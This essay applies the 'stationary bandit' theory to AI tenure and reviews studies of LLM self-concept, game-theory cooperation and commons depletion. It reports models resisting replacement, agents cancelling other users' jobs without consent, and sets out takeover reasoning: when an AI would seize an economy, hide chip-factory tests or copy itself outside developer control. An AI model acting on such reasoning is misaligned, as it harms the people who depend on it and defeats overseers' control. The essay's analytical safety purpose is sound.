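An AI's tenure also depends on which deployment we count. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from the ChatGPT app on March 11, 2026, four months after its version date, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, where its shutdown date is April 1, 2027. Olson made a similar point about frontier provinces, where a ruler's time horizon can be shorter than in the rest of the country.

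All of these models were tools that their makers could switch off whenever they liked. The dates reflect the risk of removal for an AI that people still control. An AI in charge of an economy would presumably be much harder to remove.

### Who the ruler is

Whether an AI loses anything when its developers replace it depends on what it cares about. A company runs many instances of a model at once, and each may last for only one conversation. The instances share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, which stay in service for a year or two. The company then releases a successor, which may have similar goals. So the same AI could have a tenure of an hour if it cares about its instance, 16 months if it cares about its weights, or several decades if it cares about its goals being pursued.

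In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of itself affects its answers to questions about replacement. They trained separate copies of each of five openly available models to describe "I" as the running process, the weights, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They trained each copy on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would end, without expressing a wish to continue or a view on whether ending was bad.

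The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical substitute or an unrelated one. In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and had to configure it. The successor could be a continuation of the model, be subordinate to it, or follow the human operator.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Accepted an identical substitute | Accepted an unrelated substitute | Made the successor its continuation |
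|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| This running process | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |

Models that identified with something a substitute could share mostly accepted an identical substitute but were much less willing to accept an unrelated one. Models that identified with a single process rejected both. Without the extra training, models almost always left decisions about the successor to the operator. But when Hao and Ho asked them to configure a successor that would be the last holder of their preferences, the models chose to pass those preferences on in 98% of answers.

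The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and the training dialogues had practically supplied the reasoning. A model trained on dialogues saying that any system with its goal *is* that model will accept such a system as a substitute. The experiment shows that developers can change a model's stated attitude to its successors without teaching it a new goal. It doesn't show which attitude a powerful AI would have, or that any of these models would treat an economy differently.

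Some evidence comes from models in use. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. In an interview before its retirement, Claude Opus 3 expressed the same idea more gently: "I deeply hope that my 'spark' will endure in some form".

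An AI has reason to preserve its base for a successor if it cares about what happens to the base after the handover, as it would if it wanted as many paperclips as possible in the world. It doesn't have to believe that the successor is itself, just as a king doesn't have to believe that he is his son. An AI that wants to receive as much reward as possible itself has no reason to care what happens after the handover, even if its successor is an exact copy.

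The biggest difference from a royal dynasty is that developers choose an AI's successor. If they build each AI model on the last, they might keep whatever seemed to work, like the inner circle that rewards good rulers in Besley and Reynal-Querol's model. But if they discover that an AI is misaligned, they will try to make its successor different.

### A promise to keep the weights

In the same 2025 statement, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the first steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

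Stored weights lengthen an AI's tenure only if the AI might return to power. The chance of that is not quite zero. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company kept Opus 3 available to paying users after the model's formal retirement in January 2026, though it did not commit to doing this for every model. A deposed AI that expected to return to power in ten years would have some reason to preserve the power plants.

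The promise may also make an AI less likely to resist retirement. Anthropic made it partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If an AI resists because it doesn't want to cease to exist, storing its weights removes much of that motive. Storage wouldn't remove the motive of an AI that wants the economy for some further purpose. And a company that had just shut down a dangerous AI would have good reason to break the promise, because someone could steal the weights and run them again.

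### What an AI needs from people

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argued that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also doom itself. Data centers draw electricity from a grid that people run and repair. By his figures, the graphics chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few companies at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers pass it on by working together.

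A very capable AI might work all this out for itself. Heninger replied that it couldn't be confident of its skills without testing them, and that people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force the right people to help, but that would be harder than winning over a small group, because these people are very numerous and spread over many countries.

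A reader commented on the post that an AI obviously needs people for "more than zero days", and that the interesting question is how many more. Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The objection is fair, because an AI could turn on people before it was able to make chips, if it was confident that it could make them before its existing ones wore out. It would have less time to take over electricity production, since power plants need fuel and repairs, but fuel stocks would last longer if only data centers were still using power.

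Dependence restrains an AI only if the thing it depends on would run out while the AI still cared. An AI that expects to last 16 months and doesn't care about its successors has no reason to worry that its chips will fail in six years. It can therefore treat chip engineers as expendable, even though no chips could be made without them.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, of the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI will stop depending on humans, using Cotra's self-sufficient AI as the milestone. In January, Cotra had thought that such an AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

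Lee's reasons came mostly from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose robots delivered lunches along sidewalks. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but that still hasn't happened. He thinks humanoid robots have much further to go, because their hands are clumsy and they break down too often. After someone builds a prototype as capable and durable as a human body, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of them.

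Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make them useful. If AI systems become much better at learning new tasks, progress in software would speed up progress in the physical world. She also doesn't rule out that a superintelligence could bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

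They also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will already have trained AIs on these jobs, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable.

Data on today's robots give Lee some support. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fall as they have in the past. Each year, robots have also become able to do only about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that pace, half of the work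 they can't do now would still be beyond them in 34 years.

These trends come from a period when robots had much weaker software, and Cotra forecasts that they will not continue. The price comparison is also about what employers will pay for, but an AI that wanted to be independent of people might accept robots that cost ten times as much as workers, as long as it could build enough of them.

### From millions of people to a few thousand

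An AI's dependence on people will probably end gradually. Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She thought the number could fall to thousands while millions of robots did the rest. Lee doubted this because somebody has to be at a mine in Chile and somebody else in a crawl space where a cable runs. But he expected that an AI could in principle run a whole society by instructing workers through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace people.

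The number of people an AI needs matters because it has an incentive to protect only those people and the others who keep them alive and working. If ten thousand technicians are enough, everyone except them and the people who support them falls outside the economic base. Cotra pointed out that if an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might also get by with a few it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

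In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three milestones for AIs in a sector. They reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She thought AIs might already be close to adequacy in AI research, and expected them to reach these milestones later in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants.

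In Thompson's inequality, adequacy in production means that s, the yearly yield of a stripped base, has risen above zero. The AI in the earlier example switched to seizing while people still yielded more than its robots could, so people would lose this protection somewhere between adequacy and supremacy.

### Three cases

The following cases use the numbers from the opening example, in which taxing yields 20 a year and seizing yields 100 once and then 2 a year. The AI therefore gains more by taxing if its discount factor is at least 0.816.

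**A short-lived AI with unrelated successors.** Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, close to the figure for the retired models listed above, and a 5% rate of time preference. Its successors have different goals, so it puts no value on what they collect. The last row of the opening example's table shows this case. Taxing is worth 38 and seizing is worth 102, so the AI seizes.

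**The same AI with heirs.** Suppose that nine out of ten successors share the AI's goals, and that it cares about those goals rather than its own survival. It still has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, but only a tenth of those replacements are a loss, so its effective hazard is 5%. In the 5% row of the same table, taxing is worth 210 and seizing 119, so it preserves the economy.

The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often misaligned goals would pass from one model to the next. But the AI doesn't need its successors to share its goals that often.

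| Chance of replacement each year | Share of successors that must have the same goals for taxing to win |
|---|---|
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 100% | 86% |

Even an AI that is certain to be replaced every year would tax the economy rather than strip it if six out of seven successors shared its goals. So the better developers become at removing bad goals from the next model, the less reason the current model has to look after the economy, if it already has the power to strip it. Developers should still try to remove those goals, because the alternative is one misaligned AI after another, but it would be safer to do so before a model has that much power.

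**A secure AI that knows when it will stop needing people.** This AI cannot be replaced and has a discount factor of 0.95. In the last year in which it needs people, it has no later taxes to protect, so it takes the 100. One year earlier, it can wait, which brings 20 now and 100 next year. That is worth 20 + 95, or 115. If it seizes at once, it gets 100 now and 2 next year, worth 101.9. It therefore waits. Two years before the end, waiting is worth 129 and seizing 104, and ten years before it is 220 against 115. (What the AI produces after it stops needing people is left out, on the assumption that it is the same either way.)

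A long record of restraint would therefore tell people very little about what this AI will do in the last year.

### When people see it coming

The third case assumes that people keep maintaining the economy until the day they lose it. If they know the date, they have little reason to repair a machine the year before. Suppose they stop making repairs, so that only 80 is left to seize in the last year. Waiting is then worth 20 + 76, or 96, which is less than 101.9, so the AI seizes a year early. If people foresee that too, they stop repairing things two years before the end, and the AI gains by seizing another year earlier. In principle this can continue back to the present.

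The AI seizes early if one year of neglect would destroy more than about 14% of what it could seize. Chips that last six years would lose about 17% a year if nobody replaced them and their ages were evenly spread, while power stations that last forty years would lose only 2.5%. With an overall loss of 5%, the AI would still wait, because 20 in tax plus 90 from seizing later is more than the 101.9 it would get by seizing now. But discouraged people also pay less tax, and if the tax fell from 20 to 10, waiting would be worth only 100 and the AI would seize now.

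People might also fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the idea that war destroys resources, so both sides should prefer a bargain. Bargains fail when power is shifting, because the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. An AI that will soon stop needing people is in this position. People would have a reason to shut it down while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to act before they tried. In the third case, a chance of about 14% of losing power during the year of waiting is enough to make the AI seize now.

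Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent such shifts. In the worked case, that would mean keeping AIs dependent on people so that there is never a last year. His analysis is meant for AIs with roughly human-level power, and he accepts that bargaining models don't apply to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses.

Uncertainty about when an AI might seize everything makes a sudden collapse in investment less likely. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs in an industry full of robots and nobody is sure whether those people are needed. If investors think there is a 10% chance each year that an AI will seize everything, those who would otherwise accept a 5% return would want about 17%. Many projects would not return that much, but some would, so investment would shrink without stopping. Owners would probably react more sharply if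 they saw an AI testing its own chip factory, which gives the AI a reason to hide such tests or to skip them and risk relying on an untested factory.

### Where the comparison with rulers breaks down

The first case combines a high replacement hazard with the power to strip an economy, and these rarely go together. If developers can retire an AI on 60 days' notice, it probably can't take 100 from anyone. An AI that could take only 15 would do better to keep collecting 20, however short its horizon. The combination is most likely during a transition, for example if an AI already runs much of the power grid but its developers can still switch it off. A rival AI could also make a powerful AI insecure.

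To gain from seizing assets, a short-lived AI must also be able to use them before it is retired. A dictator who expects a coup can move money to a foreign bank and live on it in exile. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips gains nothing from seizing a warehouse of zinc if its developers retire it the next day and return the zinc to its owners. In the first case, seizing is worth more than taxing only if the AI can use more than about 36 of the 100 in time. Goals whose results can last without the AI are therefore more dangerous. Finished paperclips may remain after the AI is retired, but an AI meant to keep a number on a computer high would need someone to guard the computer.

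An AI could copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, much as a ruler might flee abroad. If the copy could keep stolen chips or money, even an AI with a week left in service might gain by taking them. But the copy would still need electricity and spare parts, so it would still be a dependent AI, with a small economic base of its own to look after.

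## 2025 to 2026: Do language models take more when the future is short?

Researchers can't yet test whether a short-lived AI would plunder an economy, but they have had language models play small games in which restraint benefits a player only if the game continues. Some researchers varied the chance that a match would end, and others gave several agents a shared resource that they could use up.

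### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

If the two meet repeatedly, a defector can lose points later. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for good. Cooperating brings 3 points every round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 a round after that. This is the choice between taxing and seizing with smaller numbers, and the same inequality shows that cooperating pays off if the discount factor is at least 1/2. So a player who only wants points should cooperate as long as the chance of the match ending after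 each round is no more than 50%. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the limit is about 33%, because above that a player gains more by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

### Tournaments with different chances of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments. Six of them began with 24 players, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Every player met every other, and over five phases the successful ones multiplied while the others died out. The models' prompt included the payoffs, the moves so far, the chance of the match ending and an instruction to maximize their total score.

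| Models | Chance of ending each round | Google's model cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost always defected when the game had a 75% chance of ending, as the theory of horizons predicts, and it went from 2 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had no players left by the third phase.

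Short matches help explain GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% cooperation. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the partner has had a chance to defect. In longer matches the model often retaliated, which lowered its average. Opening moves also can't be a response to how the opponent has played, so Gemini's fall to 2% is hard to attribute to its opponents.

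The 75% tournament is the only one in which the future is short enough that a selfish player should stop cooperating with a partner who reciprocates. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran it once, with two models that behaved in opposite ways.

The models also wrote a short reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and two language models classified a tenth of these reasons by whether they mentioned the horizon. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 classified reasons and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. At 25%, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 82% of the others. OpenAI's models did the opposite, cooperating in 91% of the moves where they mentioned the horizon and in 84% of the others. In one match, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of ending but kept cooperating because this "could foster trust".

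Payne and Alloui-Cros take the models' stated reasons as evidence that they choose their moves by reasoning. The Gemini figures fit that, but a model may write a plausible reason for a move it would have made anyway.

### Five models and four stopping chances

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model directly what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each. They called the options L and R and never named the game. In one experiment, they set the chance of the match ending at 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

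Theory predicts less cooperation as that chance rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting. GPT-4o changed in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change.

Yet Llama was playing grim trigger, and two players who both use it have no reason to deviate at any of the four chances. A partner could have gained by playing differently against Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that adapted as expected. A model can therefore ignore the horizon and still play well, at least up to 50%, the highest chance tested.

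Payoffs had a clearer effect. Pal and colleagues set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 and raised x, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, from 0 to 10. Against grim trigger, cooperation is then worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least x/10. As x rose, GPT-5 went from a forgiving strategy to almost constant defection, and most of the other models also became less cooperative. Claude kept the same strategy until x reached 10.

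Adding one sentence to the prompt affected the models' choices more than any change in the stopping chance. When the prompt said "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected, even though the match was to last "several rounds". This fits poorly with the reassuring half of Olson's theory, in which a selfish agent with a long future holds back. The selfish goal itself seems to have led these models to defect.

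Older models were no more sensitive to the horizon. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to the chance of another round, which strongly affects how people play. People also cooperate much less when they keep changing partners, as a roving bandit keeps changing victims. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56% with a fixed partner to 29% with shuffled partners. The largest fall for any language model was 5 percentage points, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

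### A last round that everyone knows about

In the last round of a match, defecting brings more points than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Pal and colleagues told the five models that they would play exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated to the end, and only GPT-5 defected in the tenth round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games and found three patterns. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with the 10% to 20% typical of people. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and then dropped to zero.

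Gemini 3 Pro's record is very close to that of the secure AI that knows when it will stop needing people. From its first nine rounds alone, it would have seemed fairly cooperative.

Results for one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. Testing Google's models a year earlier would have produced a different result, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the four models that cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' study. Affonso also found that overall cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

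Deadlines can matter outside the prisoner's dilemma too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games with no stated deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both. The study had only 21 games, and those with deadlines used different crises from those without, so the crises may explain some of GPT-5.2's change. The model was also trying to avoid defeat by a rival, which is a different motive from plunder.

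### Apples, electricity and fish

Games with a resource that grows back are closer to an economic base than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector loses a partner's goodwill but doesn't destroy anything.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, had two agents pick apples in two orchards for up to 50 steps. Each orchard held at most five apples, and the chance of a new one growing at each step equaled the fraction of the five still there, so an empty orchard stayed empty. By a rough calculation, an agent that picked only when an orchard was full could take about 40 apples from it over the game, while one that stripped it would get five plus the few that grew during the picking.

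Some agents were told only to earn as much as possible. Others were also given statements from a psychological questionnaire about caring for immediate or distant consequences. Agents with the short-term statements stripped the orchards quickly, and those with the long-term statements held back when apples ran low. Both groups were close to doing as they were told, so the behavior of the agents without statements is more informative. They also stripped the orchards early, and so earned less than they could have.

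Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models by changing their internal activations instead of the prompt. In a fishery shared by five agents, steering based on the whole questionnaire led to a group reward of 289, and the fish lasted 7 rounds. Steering based on a simple statement about preferring long-term or short-term benefits led to a reward of 123, and the fish lasted 4 rounds. But pushing the models harder toward the long term didn't always raise rewards, because they left apples on the trees when it was safe to pick them.

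In all of these games, the researchers kept the length fixed and changed the agents' attitude to the future. The games therefore test patience, and they don't show what an agent would do if its tenure were less secure.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how much agents leave. Four copies of one model drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. Each had instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could hold later. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know there would be 24 rounds.

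Together the users needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve unless they cut their demand. The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled and measured how far it fell, on average, below the level at which it refilled fastest. They also calculated what four self-interested users would do at different discount factors.

| Who used the reserve | Shortfall when need equaled the fastest refill | When need was 10% higher | When need was 20% higher |
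|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 36% | 58% |
| Calculated users, discount factor 0.90 | 0% | 36% | 58% |
| Calculated users, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, 29 of the 30 runs with real models nearly emptied the reserve. More than 90% of the resulting electricity shortage came in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly harmed themselves.

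The models behaved like users with a discount factor of 0.90 or slightly more, as would a perfectly patient user with up to a 10% chance of being replaced each round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against treating this as the models' own discount factor, since poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same decline. Gemini's shortfall fell from 46% to 10% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from poor planning. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to the other two models.

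The calculations also separate the effect of a short horizon from that of competition. At a discount factor of 0.90, four separate users drained the reserve, but a single planner acting for all four preserved it. Olson's ruler is in the planner's position, so the draining of this reserve is weak evidence of what one AI would do with a base of its own.

Agents sometimes exhaust a stock by mistake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents in a simulated pasture that took almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds, then destroyed the resource in a single round by dividing up the whole stock instead of half. The paper also describes a shared fishery that ran for 120 rounds with a known end, where the best plan is to empty it in the final rounds. An observer who saw only that the stock was gone could not tell an arithmetic error from a rational last harvest, though the round in which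 it happened would be a strong hint.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the highest possible value.

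| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

One agent with a stake in every job did better than many with a stake in a few, which appears to fit Olson's idea of encompassing interest, but greed explains only part of what went wrong in the teams. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, yet those runs usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request at once.

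In Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents met the scheduling goal for 71% of urgent patients, against 84% for a single agent. With firmer rules about booking patients the same day, the teams reached 95%. The study didn't vary how long the agents expected to stay, and the computing budget didn't grow back, so the results are evidence about the number of takers, not about time horizons.

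### A test that would count

The main weakness of the prisoner's dilemma as evidence is that language models are trained on text about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorized answers of little use. This is fair for individual moves, but textbooks also include the advice to defect when a match will probably end at once.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found signs of this kind of recall. Four players each had 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared pot. The largest model he tested, Qwen 2.5 32B, put in about 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But it almost never cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt identified that round as the last. The model seems to have linked open-ended games with cooperation without inferring what an ending implies.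 It is small by current standards, and Gemini 3 Pro clearly does react to a last round.

The games also differ from Olson's case in who holds power. A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can retaliate equally, whereas a ruler's subjects can mostly just produce less. Nobody takes over a player's points when a match ends, as a new ruler would take over the economy. Tests in which developers tell a model that they will replace it more closely resemble a ruler losing power. Some models have argued against replacement or misbehaved to avoid it, but those tests didn't measure how a model treats a resource in the time it has left.

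A better experiment would give one model sole control of a stock that grows back, with a fixed goal, and vary only the chance that a system with a different goal takes over. With the numbers from the opening example and no impatience, the model should take 20 a round if that chance is below about 18% and seize the 100 if it is higher. If seizing brings 200 instead, the threshold drops to about 9%. So at a chance of 12%, the model should keep taking 20 in the first version and seize in the second, although the prompts differ by only one number. A model that had only learned to associate short games with defection would do the same in both.

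Switching near those limits would be good evidence for the horizon claim, especially if the model showed restraint again when it learned that its successor shared its goal. Taking the same amount at every level of risk would count against the claim, at least for that model. The worst result would be a model that seized everything even when nobody could replace it and waiting would clearly have brought it more. Some of the agents in the orchards came close to this. Making such an agent more secure against replacement would not protect anyone who depended on the stock.
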